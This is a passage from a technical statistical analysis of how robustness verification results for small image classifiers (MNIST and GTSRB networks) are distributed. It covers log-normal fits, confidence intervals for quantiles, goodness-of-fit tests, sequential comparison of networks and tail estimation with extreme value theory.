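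The first difference would make the robustness margin far too large. With a raw mean of 0.072, a raw standard deviation of 0.038 and 100 images, the printed formulas give a margin between 0.996 and 1.02. A change of 1 turns a black pixel white, so no useful classifier could have such a margin. The margins in the paper's graphs are a few hundredths, so the experiment must have used logarithms.

Dividing by n matters much less. It makes s 2.5% too small for 20 images and 0.5% too small for 100, which moves both ends of the interval up slightly and makes the network look a little more robust.

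In small samples, intervals of the form "estimate ± margin of error" are a poor substitute for the exact interval, which is based on the noncentral t distribution. Shieh compares the two and finds that, for low percentiles, both ends of the ± interval are usually too high. Dunnam, in *Confidence intervals for normal quantiles*, tested the exact interval on 100,000 simulated samples per setting. It contained the true quantile 95% of the time even with five values per sample, far fewer than order statistics need. This accuracy depends on the logarithms being normally distributed.

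Statistical software can calculate the noncentral t quantiles. There is also a good approximation for $t/\sqrt n$, the number of standard deviations to subtract from the mean:

$$\frac{1.645\pm\sqrt{1.645^2-ab}}{a},\qquad a=1-\frac{1.96^2}{2(n-1)},\qquad b=1.645^2-\frac{1.96^2}{n}$$

The plus sign gives the lower end of the interval, and the minus sign gives the upper end. SAS's *Methods for Computing Statistical Intervals* advises against using this approximation for fewer than eight values.

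Taking logarithms also makes the method sensitive to how the verifier's results are recorded. A single recorded value of 0 makes the calculation impossible because zero has no logarithm, and Bosman and colleagues obtained such values for several convolutional networks. Rounding can matter too, especially for small values. On the MNIST grid, the logarithms of the neighbouring values 0.003 and 0.005 differ by 0.51, while those of 0.103 and 0.105 differ by only 0.02.

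### A worked example

For the MNIST network relu_9_200, Bosman and colleagues report a mean critical ε of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038 on the first hundred training images. For a log-normal distribution, these two figures determine the parameters on the logarithmic scale:

$$s^2=\ln\Big(1+\frac{0.038^2}{0.072^2}\Big)=0.246,\qquad s=0.496$$

$$\bar y=\ln 0.072-\frac{0.246}{2}=-2.754$$

The estimated 5% quantile is then

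$$\exp(-2.754-1.645\times0.496)\approx0.028$$

According to this fit, 95% of images withstand a perturbation of 0.028, or about 7 of the 255 brightness steps.

With 100 images, the interval extends from 1.99 to 1.37 standard deviations below the mean, which gives 0.024 to 0.032. With 20 images, the numbers are 2.59 and 1.09, and the interval is 0.018 to 0.037. The symmetric approximation would put it at 0.020 to 0.040. For comparison, the last column below gives the typical order-statistic interval if the critical values follow exactly this log-normal distribution:

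| Images | Fitted log-normal | Order statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.018–0.037 | too few images |
| 100 | 0.024–0.032 | 0.022–0.034 |
| 200 | 0.025–0.031 | 0.024–0.032 |

The fit achieves with 100 images what order statistics achieve with 200, as the variance formulas predict.

Fitting a log-normal distribution to the 400 further training images, which have a mean of 0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.033, again gives a 5th percentile of 0.028. The estimate is stable, but this doesn't show that 5% of images fall below 0.028, because both calculations assume a log-normal distribution.

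The real data give some reason to doubt the log-normal fit. *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Kielhöfer, 2024), a master's thesis that preceded the joint paper, reports an order-statistic interval of 0.009 to 0.033 for relu_9_200, from about 100 images. The upper end roughly matches the fitted curve, but the lower end is far below the expected 0.022. At least two images in that sample had critical values below 0.011, which would be very unlikely under the fitted curve.

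The example started from the raw mean and standard deviation because Bosman and colleagues don't publish those of the logarithms. Using the individual values would give a lower margin. The least robust training image has a recorded value of 0.003, more than six standard deviations below the mean on the logarithmic scale. Adding one such image to 94 others that match the curve increases s from 0.50 to 0.58 and lowers the estimated margin from 0.028 to 0.024. An unusual image can change the estimate a lot because every image influences it. Order statistics would hardly change if the lowest value were 0.003 instead of 0.013.

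### The experiment with three networks

In Kielhöfer and colleagues' resampling experiment on net, net_256x4 and relu_4_1024, the log-normal fit needed about 100 images per network to reliably identify the more robust one, half as many as order statistics needed. Like order statistics, it rarely identified the wrong network as more robust.

The fitted intervals became narrower on average than the order-statistic intervals at around 20 images. By around 100 images, almost all of them were narrower.

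Below 20 images, the order-statistic intervals were narrower on average than the fitted ones, but their widths ranged from almost 0 to 0.04. Their narrowness is no advantage because they often miss the quantile. For ten images, the paper's formula chooses the smallest and third-smallest values as endpoints, and by the binomial calculation that interval contains the 5% quantile only 39% of the time. This is why the order-statistic intervals for net and relu_4_1024 so often failed to overlap in small samples, although the two networks have equal margins. Their fitted intervals still overlapped, even with ten images.

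In the MNIST measurements by Bosman and colleagues, measuring one image took about 1.4 processor hours for net and about 5 each for relu_4_1024 and net_256x4. Measuring 100 images instead of 200 for both networks in a comparison saves about 660 processor hours for net and net_256x4, and about 1,000 for relu_4_1024 and net_256x4.

These image counts depend on how different the networks are. Kielhöfer's thesis gives intervals from about a thousand images of 0.017 to 0.025 for net_256x4 and 0.009 to 0.017 for net, so the margins differ by a factor of about 1.6. (The joint paper calls net the more robust of the two, which is probably a slip.) Suppose both networks have log-normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, and let r be the ratio of their margins. For a 95% chance that the two fitted intervals separate, each network needs about

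$$n\approx\frac{23}{(\ln r)^2}$$

images. For r = 1.6 this is 104, in good agreement with the experiment. For r = 1.2 it is 690. "About 100 images" is therefore the right number for networks as different as these, but too few for networks that are closer together.

### How much the experiment shows about accuracy

A narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true margin about as often as it should. This is easy to check when the samples come from a stored pool of values, because the pool's 5% quantile is known exactly. One could count how many of the thousand intervals at each sample size contain that quantile, which should be about 950.

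Kielhöfer and colleagues used a much weaker criterion. For each sample size, they took the range from the 2.5% quantile of the thousand lower limits to the 97.5% quantile of the thousand upper limits, which is much wider than a typical interval. They considered the method accurate if this range overlapped with the order-statistic interval from 850 draws. The method would still pass if every interval missed the true margin, with half lying entirely above it and half entirely below.

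The thesis applied a stricter test to an earlier method and got worse results. That method was Bayesian. It started with all medians up to 0.4 being equally plausible, then updated the probabilities of different log-normal curves with each new image. It also allowed for the grid by using the probability that a critical value lies between two neighbouring grid points, rather than treating the recorded value as exact. Kielhöfer ran it 100 times per network, with about 30 images each time, and counted how often the result overlapped with the order-statistic interval from about a thousand images:

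| Network | Order statistics, about 1,000 images | Average fitted interval, about 30 images | Fitted intervals that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| net | 0.009–0.017 | 0.010–0.017 | 95 of 100 |
| net_256x4 | 0.017–0.025 | 0.017–0.031 | 81 of 100 |
| relu_4_1024 | 0.007–0.015 | 0.010–0.022 | 86 of 100 |

If both intervals were sound, they should almost always overlap. On average, the fitted intervals for net_256x4 and relu_4_1024 also extended too high, which is dangerous because it could make the networks seem safer than they are. Kielhöfer concluded that the log-normal assumption was a step in the right direction but too strong to rely on.

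Numerical errors probably explain some of the failures that Kielhöfer attributes to the restrictive log-normal assumption. The program stopped adding images when the interval was narrow enough or when every possible margin had a calculated probability of zero. It usually stopped for the second reason. But a log-normal distribution gives every positive range of values some probability, so an exact calculation could never reach zero. Some of the resulting intervals were also only 0.0001 to 0.0004 wide, far narrower than 30 images could justify.

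The joint paper replaced this method with the noncentral t interval, which avoids those numerical problems. The paper's results are better evidence that the standard interval can rank networks than that its limits are correct, because two intervals that are both too high can still be in the right order.

The method ranked net_256x4 correctly, even though this is the one network of the original 12 for which Bosman and colleagues had rejected the log-normal distribution. A moderate departure from the assumed shape therefore doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison at the 5% quantile. However, the joint paper compared networks only at that quantile, and a curve that is about right there can still be badly wrong at the 1% quantile.

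For each network, the samples and the intervals used as ground truth all came from one pool of about a thousand values. This is a reasonable way to study sampling error, since each pool acts as a small population, but it can't show whether the pool represents other images. The study also covers only three populations, all from conventionally trained MNIST networks, and Kielhöfer and colleagues call for tests on more networks.

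### Adding images until the intervals separate

Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend measuring images progressively and recalculating both networks' intervals until they no longer overlap. This avoids unnecessary verification when the networks differ a lot. But the error rates in their experiment are for sample sizes fixed in advance, and each additional check is another chance to draw the wrong conclusion.

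Waiting for two networks' 95% intervals to separate is a very cautious rule if the intervals are checked only once. Suppose the networks have equal margins, and their estimates come from separate samples and have the same standard error. The intervals separate only if the estimates differ by more than 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 times that standard error. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one estimate, so the difference must exceed 2.77 of its own standard errors, which happens by chance in 0.6% of comparisons.

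Repeated checks remove much of this caution. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false separation rises to about 3%. If the researcher recalculates after every image from the 20th to the 850th, it is roughly 8%. Without an upper limit on the number of images, the intervals of two equally robust networks are certain to separate eventually, because each new image changes the estimates slightly and at some point chance produces a large enough difference.

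Stopping at the moment of separation also exaggerates the difference between the networks, because the researcher is more likely to stop when chance has pushed the two estimates apart. The ranking may well be right, but the estimated ratio of the margins will tend to be too far from 1.

A direct interval for the ratio of the two margins needs fewer images than waiting for separation. Dunnam describes one for log-normal data, based on the difference between the two quantiles on the logarithmic scale. The researcher draws many pairs of random values from the two noncentral t distributions and uses each pair to calculate one plausible difference:

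$$\Big(\bar y_1-t_1\frac{s_1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\Big)-\Big(\bar y_2-t_2\frac{s_2}{\sqrt{n_2}}\Big)$$

Converting the middle 95% of these differences back from logarithms gives the interval for the ratio. If the interval doesn't include 1, one network has the larger margin.

On the first hundred training images, net_256x2 had a mean of 0.037 and a standard deviation of 0.015, which gives a fitted margin of 0.018. The margin of relu_9_200 is 1.56 times as large, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 1.9 for the ratio, based on 100 images per network. This calculation treats the two samples as independent, and a paired method would probably give a narrower interval.

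Under the same assumptions as before, fitting a log-normal distribution reduces the 23 in the formula for the number of images to about 15. For networks whose margins differ by a factor of 1.2, that means about 460 images per network instead of 690.

A single check of the ratio has a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally robust networks, rather than 0.6%, so repeated checks are more likely to produce a false result. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance to about 19%. The researcher can prevent this increase by planning the checks in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With checks at 50, 100, 200 and 400 images, each would use a 98.75% interval, and the total risk would stay at or below 5% if the log-normal assumption holds. If the networks are still indistinguishable after 400 images, the researcher stops and reports that the data don't show which one is more robust.

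## Whether robustness values follow a log-normal distribution

The savings from a log-normal fit depend on whether critical values follow that distribution. Bosman and colleagues' KS test rejected it for only one of the 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, net_256x4, but their results for other kinds of network were much less favourable.

### Results for other networks

In the table, "passed" means the KS test did not reject a log-normal distribution. "FGSM" marks networks trained on examples generated by a fast one-step attack.

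| Network | Training method | Result, training images | Result, test images | Mean recorded ε, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nn | standard | passed | passed | 0.031 |
| MNIST, nn | FGSM | rejected | rejected | 0.174 |
| MNIST, nn | PGD | rejected | rejected | 0.268 |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | standard | passed | passed | 0.073 |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | FGSM | rejected | rejected | 0.223 |
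| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | PGD | passed | rejected | 0.290 |
| MNIST, convSmall (convolutional) | standard | rejected | rejected | 0.138 |
| MNIST, convSmall (convolutional) | PGD | passed | passed | 0.159 |
| MNIST, convMedG (convolutional) | standard | rejected | rejected | 0.127 |
| MNIST, convMedG (convolutional) | PGD | rejected | rejected | 0.288 |
| GTSRB, 6_256 | standard | rejected | rejected | 0.008 |
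| GTSRB, 6_256 | FGSM | passed | passed | 0.023 |
| GTSRB, 6_256 | PGD | passed | passed | 0.027 |
| GTSRB, 7_1024 | standard | rejected | rejected | 0.007 |
| GTSRB, 7_1024 | FGSM | passed | rejected | 0.014 |
| GTSRB, 7_1024 | PGD | rejected | passed | 0.015 |

Bosman and colleagues tested eight adversarially trained MNIST networks on both sets of images, and 12 of the 16 tests rejected the log-normal distribution. Adversarial training can't be the only reason for such rejections, because both conventionally trained convolutional networks also failed the test, although large verification gaps may have distorted their curves. On GTSRB, by contrast, the 6_256 network failed only when trained conventionally.

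The CIFAR-10 results are of little use because too many images have no recorded value.

Recorded values of zero are another obstacle, since a log-normal variable is always positive. Bosman and colleagues therefore marked the test as invalid for the convolutional GTSRB networks and for one CIFAR-10 network, but they don't seem to have applied this rule consistently. The adversarially trained versions of 6_256 passed on test images, although the lowest recorded value was zero for both. More oddly, conv_big, a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, passed on test images with a mean recorded ε of 0.000. The smallest positive value on the grid was 0.0039, so at least 87% of the recorded values must have been zero. A log-normal cumulative distribution is 0% at zero, so it would differ from the recorded distribution by at least 87 percentage points. The network can only have passed if someone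 removed the zeros first, which would have left about six images.

### Two faults in the ordinary test

The ordinary KS test assumes that the theoretical curve was chosen without using the data. With 100 values, it rejects the curve if the largest distance from the staircase exceeds 13.6 percentage points. But nobody knows a network's true μ and λ, so researchers usually estimate them from the same values they test. This fits the curve to the data, which makes the distance smaller than it would be for the true curve.

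The statistician Hubert Lilliefors worked out corrected thresholds by simulation in 1967. For a normal distribution with both parameters estimated, which covers the log-normal case after taking logarithms, the thresholds at the 5% level are about:

| Images | Ordinary KS test | Lilliefors test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 8.9 points |
| 400 | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |

Using the ordinary threshold after fitting the curve makes the test reject a true log-normal distribution in roughly one sample in 10,000 instead of one in 20. Bosman and colleagues describe the ordinary test and report no correction. If they made none, a network could have passed with a distance of 12 points, which a corrected test would have rejected. The 11 passes would then be weaker evidence for a log-normal distribution than they appear, and the rejection of net_256x4 would be stronger evidence against one.

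The second fault comes from the grid of ε values, which makes many images share the same recorded value. The KS test can work for variables that aren't continuous, as Bosman and colleagues argue, if the theoretical curve has the same jumps as the data, but a log-normal curve is smooth. If a share s of the images has the same recorded value, the data's staircase curve jumps by s there, so any smooth curve must be at least s/2 away from it on one side of the jump.

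On GTSRB this could explain the reversed pattern. Suppose the critical values of the conventionally trained 6_256 were log-normal, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale and a mean equal to the recorded one. The grid step of 0.0039 is about half that mean, so around 34% of the images would share a single grid value. The distance would then be at least 17 points, and the test would reject a distribution that really was log-normal. With PGD training, the mean is about three times as large, so the fullest grid value would hold only about 13% of the images and the test would probably pass. The difference in test results may therefore be unrelated to the shape of the true distributions.

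The grid can't explain the failures of the adversarially trained fully connected MNIST networks. Their mean critical values are around 0.2 or 0.3, about a hundred times the grid step, and their average verification gaps are 0.003. These networks are the clearest cases where the robustness distribution is not log-normal.

A simulation can correct both faults. The researcher fits a log-normal curve to the real data, draws a thousand artificial samples from it and rounds their values down to the same grid as the data. The researcher then fits a new curve to each sample and records the distance between the sample and its curve. If fewer than 5% of these distances are at least as large as the distance for the real data, the researcher rejects the log-normal distribution at the 5% level.

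### The same test with 400 images

Bosman and colleagues measured 400 further training images for five of the networks. On these images, the KS test rejected the log-normal distribution even for relu_9_200, net_256x6, nn and net_256x2, which had all passed with a hundred images. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples, especially when the data are discrete.

The size of the sample is not a good reason to dismiss the result. The lower threshold, 6.8 points instead of 13.6, allows for it, so the larger sample increases the chance of detecting a real departure from a log-normal distribution without increasing the risk of rejecting a true one. Bosman, Münz and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared training and test images in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*. With about a thousand images of each kind,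 they found a significant difference for net that the first hundred of each had not revealed.

Discreteness is a better objection, and its effect can be estimated from the published means and standard deviations. If the critical values of relu_9_200, net_256x4 and net_256x6 were log-normal, the most common grid value would hold about 3% of the images, which would add at most 1.6 points to the distance. When the curve is fitted to the same data, chance adds more than 4.4 points in only 5% of samples. The total of 6.0 points is below the ordinary threshold of 6.8, so the grid is unlikely to have caused these three rejections. For net_256x2 and nn, whose critical values are smaller, the grid adds about 3 points and could have caused the rejections.

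The 400 values may have been tested against the curve shown beside them in the published graphs, which was fitted to the first hundred images. Such a test would reject a true log-normal distribution at least 15% of the time, because the curve has its own sampling error. Even so, five rejections out of five would be surprising if all five distributions were log-normal. Most likely, at least some of them depart from the log-normal shape by an amount too small to detect with a hundred images.

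### How far off is too far

No real distribution is exactly log-normal, and with enough images the test would reject any of them, so the size of the misfit is more informative than a p-value for someone who wants to use the log-normal curve. Kielhöfer concluded from about a thousand images per network that robustness distributions are "not log-normal, but close to it". But he compared only the 5% quantile, which is little evidence of how well the rest of the curve fits.

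The distance between the fitted curve $\hat F$ and the true curve F can't exceed the sum of two other distances:

$$\sup_\varepsilon|\hat F-F|\ \le\ \sup_\varepsilon|\hat F-F_n|+\sup_\varepsilon|F_n-F|$$

The first term on the right is the KS distance before multiplying by √n, which the researcher can calculate. With 95% confidence, the second term is no larger than the half-width of the distribution-free band, which is 13.6 points for 100 images and 6.8 for 400. So if the fitted curve is at most 7 points from a staircase of 400 values, the true curve is within about 14 points of the fitted curve everywhere, with the same confidence. With 100 images, the researcher can't use this bound to establish that the log-normal curve is accurate to within 10 points, even if the fit looks perfect. To establish that it is accurate to within 5 points, the researcher would need about 2,050 images if the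 observed distance were 2 points.

How much misfit is acceptable depends on what the fit is supposed to improve. At the median, the estimated robust accuracy has a standard error of 5.0 points if it comes directly from a staircase of 100 values, and 4.0 points if it comes from a fitted log-normal curve. The misfit adds to the error of the fitted curve, so fitting gives the smaller overall error only if the misfit at that ε is below

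$$\sqrt{5.0^2-4.0^2}=3.0\ \text{points}$$

With 400 images, the limit drops to 1.5 points. A curve with a misfit of 5 points would still be good enough for a rough picture of the network, but the staircase would estimate robust accuracy near the median more accurately. Researchers with more images therefore have less reason to fit a curve that is only approximately right.

Published figures also allow a simple check of the whole shape for two networks. Two points on a log-normal curve determine both of its parameters and therefore its mean, which can be compared with the measured one. The robust accuracies below come from the thousand-image samples of Bosman, Münz and colleagues, and the measured means from the first hundred test and training images:

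| Network | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.012 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.04 | Mean of the log-normal curve through both points | Measured mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 94.8% | 40.4% | 0.042 | 0.038–0.042 |
| relu_4_1024 | 93.9% | 71.9% | 0.18 | 0.068–0.073 |

For net, the log-normal curve predicts the mean very well. For relu_4_1024, the prediction is about two and a half times too large. A log-normal curve that matches this network's share of fragile images would also make about 24% of images extremely robust, with critical values above 0.2, but the measured mean is so low that few images can be that robust. Sampling error can't plausibly explain such a large discrepancy. Yet relu_4_1024 had passed the KS test on both training and test images, which again shows that passing with a hundred images is weak evidence of a log-normal distribution.

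### The study that found normal distributions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* that critical values often follow a normal distribution without being log-transformed. They wanted to detect adversarial inputs while a network is in use. Such inputs tend to have much smaller critical values than correctly classified images, and attacks would be harder if the attacker also had to reproduce the usual distribution of these values.

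Liu and colleagues trained 34 small networks, 31 for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, and took the first 100 correctly classified test images for each. They then used the D'Agostino-Pearson test, which checks whether the data's asymmetry and tail weight match a normal distribution. According to the text, 25 networks passed and 9 failed, but 12 of the p-values in the table are below the threshold of 0.05. The researchers treated the values as normally distributed for every network with a p-value above the threshold, although a sample of 100 can pass because it is too small to reveal a difference.

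Bosman and colleagues write that their results contradict this finding, but the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues used an incomplete verifier for nearly all their networks, so their values are lower bounds that may be far below the critical ε. They could compare the bounds with near-exact values for only one network, which had three hidden layers of 30 neurons. Its nonzero bounds were between 44% and 100% of the near-exact values. If the bounds fall further below the critical values at large ε, where more neurons can change sign, they shorten the long right tail of a log-normal distribution and make it look more symmetric. However, neither the bounds nor the near-exact values for that network passed the test for normality. Liu and colleagues' study therefore contains no network whose critical values are known to be normally distributed.

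The KS test with a hundred images is also poor at distinguishing a log-normal distribution from a normal one. In the MNIST networks, the log-normal distribution typically has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. It differs by at most about 10 percentage points from the normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation. An ordinary threshold is 13.6 points, so both curves would usually pass on the same data. The D'Agostino-Pearson test would separate them much better because this log-normal distribution is strongly asymmetric. Bosman and colleagues report no test of a normal curve on their own values.

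Sometimes the mean and standard deviation are enough to rule out a normal distribution. For the training images of nn, they are 0.030 and 0.022, so a normal distribution would give about 9% of the images a negative critical ε, which is impossible. For net_256x2, they are 0.037 and 0.015, so less than 1% of the values would be negative, and a normal distribution isn't obviously wrong.

### Where the shape might come from

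A network's gradients are one possible source of a log-normal shape. Let m(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the image keeps its class as long as m stays positive. The gradient describes how quickly m changes when each pixel changes. If m is roughly linear near the image, the worst perturbation of size ε moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction and lowers m by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Setting the result to zero gives

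$$\varepsilon^*\approx\frac{m(x_0)}{\sum_i|\partial m/\partial x_i|}$$

For the invented two-pixel image from the beginning, the difference in scores is 0.3 and the slopes are 1 and −1, so the formula gives 0.3/2 = 0.15, the correct value. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

$$\ln\varepsilon^*\approx\ln m(x_0)-\ln\sum_i|\partial m/\partial x_i|$$

If the two terms on the right are jointly normal across images, the critical ε is log-normal.

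Bosman and colleagues suggest a connection with a 2021 paper by Chmiel and colleagues, *Neural Gradients are Near-Lognormal*, but say that the exact relationship is unknown. The connection is quite indirect, because Chmiel and colleagues studied individual gradient values inside a network during training, whereas the formula uses the total slope at the input and how it varies between images. Log-normal individual values don't guarantee a log-normal total, and the score difference in the numerator has its own distribution. Testing this explanation would be quick, since calculating m and its gradient for a thousand images takes seconds and doesn't require a verifier. For images with known critical values, the test would also show how accurate the linear approximation is.

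Adversarial training could destroy the log-normal shape because it uses a fixed perturbation size. Once an image withstands perturbations of that size, training does little to make the network more robust there, but it continues to improve robustness on less robust images. Critical values should then cluster near or slightly above the training ε, with a tail of images for which training failed. The means in the MNIST experiments fit this account, at 0.174 and 0.223 for the fully connected networks trained with FGSM at 0.2, and 0.268 and 0.290 for those trained with PGD at 0.3.

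Robustness on MNIST also has an upper limit. A perturbation of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which the network assigns to one class, so images of the other nine classes must have critical values below 0.5. Training at 0.3 pushes many critical values into the narrow range just below this limit, whereas a log-normal distribution has no upper limit.

The PGD-trained relu_4_1024 shows how badly a log-normal distribution can fit. Of the test images it classifies correctly, about 87% are still classified correctly under a PGD attack at ε = 0.2, and 81% at 0.3. A log-normal curve through these two points would have a median of about 1.2, which is more than the difference between black and white. The attack results are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, but small corrections would not make the fit plausible. For the FGSM-trained version, the same calculation gives a plausible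 median of about 0.22, although the KS test rejected log-normality for that network too. A fixed training ε may therefore explain some of the failures better than others. Training the same architecture at several values of ε would show whether the cluster of critical values moves with the training ε.

Differences in robustness between digits could cause a milder departure from a log-normal distribution in any MNIST network. Even if the critical values for each digit were exactly log-normal, combining digits with different medians would generally produce a distribution that isn't.

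Suppose half of the images come from classes with a median critical ε of 0.03 and half from classes with a median of 0.09, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. The combined distribution differs by up to about 5 percentage points from the log-normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation on that scale. This misfit would almost always pass the ordinary test with 100 images and would be much easier to detect with 400 or more. Kielhöfer suggests a mixture model as a less restrictive alternative to a single log-normal curve. A simple version fits one curve per class, but it needs enough images of every class to estimate ten pairs of parameters. This loses much of the saving in images that made the log-normal distribution attractive.

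## The least robust images

Suppose a network classifies a million photographs of traffic signs a day, and a tiny perturbation can change its classification of 0.1% of them. About a thousand photographs a day are then vulnerable, however robust the typical one is. Safety questions therefore often concern the lower tail of the robustness distribution.

### A good fit with a wrong tail

The KS test is a poor check on the tail of a fitted log-normal curve. In a sample of 97 images, each image raises the staircase by about 0.01, and the ordinary test rejects a curve only if its largest distance from the staircase exceeds 0.138. If the curve puts almost no images near zero, as many as 13 could still have critical values there, and the distance there would be below the threshold.

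The MNIST network net_256x6 passed the test. Bosman and colleagues report a mean critical ε of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035 for its 97 correctly classified training images. The same calculation as for relu_9_200 gives a log-normal distribution with a mean of −2.754 and a standard deviation of 0.466 on the log scale.

The smallest recorded value was 0.001, so the verifier proved that ε safe but not the next one on the grid, 0.003. If it found a counterexample at 0.003, the critical ε of this image is below 0.003. On the logarithmic scale, that is

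$$\frac{\ln 0.003+2.754}{0.466}=-6.55$$

standard deviations from the mean. The log-normal distribution gives such an image a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. The smallest recorded value among the 98 test images was also 0.001.

The fit may be too narrow because, as with relu_9_200, it starts from the raw mean and standard deviation instead of the individual logarithms. If the other 96 images matched the curve, a value of 0.001 would raise the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale from 0.47 to about 0.63. Even with a standard deviation of 0.65 and the same median, the probability of a critical ε below 0.003 is only about one in a million. This wider curve also differs from the narrower one by up to 8 percentage points elsewhere, so it would probably fit the other images worse.

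Standard deviations are available for five of the 12 networks. The table compares the smallest value among each network's training images with the range that would contain it in 95% of samples from the fitted log-normal distribution. The last column gives the chance that at least one image in the sample has a critical ε below the next grid value.

| Network | Images | Expected smallest value | Recorded smallest value | Chance of a value this small |
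|---|---|---|---|---|
| net_256x2 | 99 | 0.009–0.017 | 0.011 | 47% |
| nn | 80 | 0.003–0.008 | 0.001 | 6% |
| relu_9_200 | 95 | 0.011–0.026 | 0.003 | 1 in 70,000 |
| net_256x6 | 97 | 0.013–0.028 | 0.001 | 1 in 360 million |
| net_256x4 | 98 | 0.013–0.028 | 0.001 | 1 in 800 million |

The log-normal tail is plausible for net_256x2 and barely possible for nn. It is far too thin for the other three networks, although only net_256x4 failed the KS test with a hundred images.

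Some images are likely to be very fragile, because correctly classified images can lie as close to a boundary between classes as misclassified ones do. net_256x6 misclassifies about 2% of the test images. Suppose, for illustration, that these are spread evenly over distances of up to 0.02 from the boundary, and that correctly classified images are equally dense on the other side. About 0.3% of images would then have a critical ε below 0.003, and a sample of 98 would have a 25% chance of containing one. Under this assumption, the share of images with a critical ε below a small threshold is proportional to the threshold. Under a log-normal distribution, that share shrinks faster than any power of the threshold, so practically no images lie very close to a boundary.

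### Checking for a time-out

The value 0.001 could also be an artefact, if the verifier ran out of time or memory at 0.003 and several larger values of ε. Such critical terminations were rare for the 12 networks, but the published totals don't show whether they affected the most fragile images. A time-out at 0.003 would be unusual, though, because proofs tend to be easy at such a small ε.

To check whether the low value is genuine, the researcher looks up the smallest counterexample found for the image. If it is at 0.003, the value is genuine. If it is larger, an attack at 0.003 may find a counterexample within seconds. If the attack fails, the researcher can run the verifier again with more time and memory, or use a different verifier. Doing this for every image would take too long, but a few extra hours of computing are practical for the one or two images that determine the lower tail.

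### Interpolation and extrapolation

Estimating the 5% quantile from 100 images is interpolation, because about five of the measured values lie below it. The 0.1% quantile requires extrapolation, because there is a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 values lies below it. That estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

A researcher who assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution needs a larger sample to estimate a lower quantile. The third column below gives the number of images needed for the smallest measured value to be a lower limit on the quantile with 95% confidence, calculated in the same way as the zero-failure bound. The fourth gives the number needed for about five values to lie below the quantile, as with the 5% quantile and 100 images. The last column converts this number into computing time at the MNIST average of three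 and a half processor hours per image.

| Quantile | Values expected below it among 100 images | Images for a lower limit | Images for about five values below it | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 59 | 100 | 350 |
| 1% | 1 | 299 | 500 | 1,750 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2,995 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 29,956 | 50,000 | 175,000 |

For net_256x6, the log-normal fit with a standard deviation of 0.47 puts the 0.1% quantile at 0.015, and the wider fit puts it at 0.009. If the share of images with robustness below ε were proportional to ε near zero, as in the illustration above, the quantile would be 0.001. The highest estimate is 15 times the lowest, but a KS test on a hundred images could not reliably distinguish between the three distributions.

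Someone interested only in the tail doesn't need the exact critical ε of every image. They can choose a low threshold u, such as 0.03, and run the verifier once per image at that ε. Only the images that fail need a full search. If 5% of 2,000 images fail, this takes 2,000 single queries and 100 searches. In the MNIST experiments an average query took about 18 minutes of processor time, so the total would be roughly 950 hours instead of 7,000. It would probably be less, because queries at small ε tend to be fast.

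### Fitting only the smallest values

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest or smallest values in a sample. Its central result, the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. The family depends only on the tail of the original distribution. Reversing the sign of the data gives the corresponding result for the minimum.

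A related theorem describes all the values beyond a threshold. Applied to the lower tail, it concerns the images with a critical ε below u, and how far below u their values lie. If u is low enough, the distribution of this shortfall is approximately a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(u-\varepsilon^*>y\mid\varepsilon^*<u)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here β sets the scale, and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. For ξ = 0 the formula becomes $e^{-y/\beta}$. The fit uses the images above u only for their number, which determines what share of the population lies below u.

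A critical ε cannot be negative, so the shortfall cannot exceed u. If images can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between classes, the distribution must end exactly at ε = 0. This fixes β at −ξu, with ξ negative, and the formula reduces to a power law with one unknown, k = −1/ξ:

$$F(\varepsilon)\approx F(u)\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{u}\Big)^k$$

Halving ε halves the share of vulnerable images when k = 1, as in the illustration with the boundary, and cuts it to a quarter when k = 2. The estimate of 1/k is the average of $\ln(u/\varepsilon^*)$ over the images with $\varepsilon^*$ below u.

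In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 images have a critical ε below u = 0.03, and the estimate of k is 2. The 0.1% quantile is then the ε at which

$$0.05\times\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{0.03}\Big)^2=0.001,\qquad\text{so}\quad\varepsilon\approx0.004$$

The uncertainty in k gives a 95% interval of about 0.002 to 0.007. With only 100 images, five of them below the threshold u, the same estimate of k would give an interval from 0.00007 to 0.012. The upper end is about 160 times the lower end, even without the uncertainty in the share of images below u, so 100 images are too few for this method. A log-normal fit to the same images would give a much narrower interval, but only because it assumes that the robust images determine the tail.

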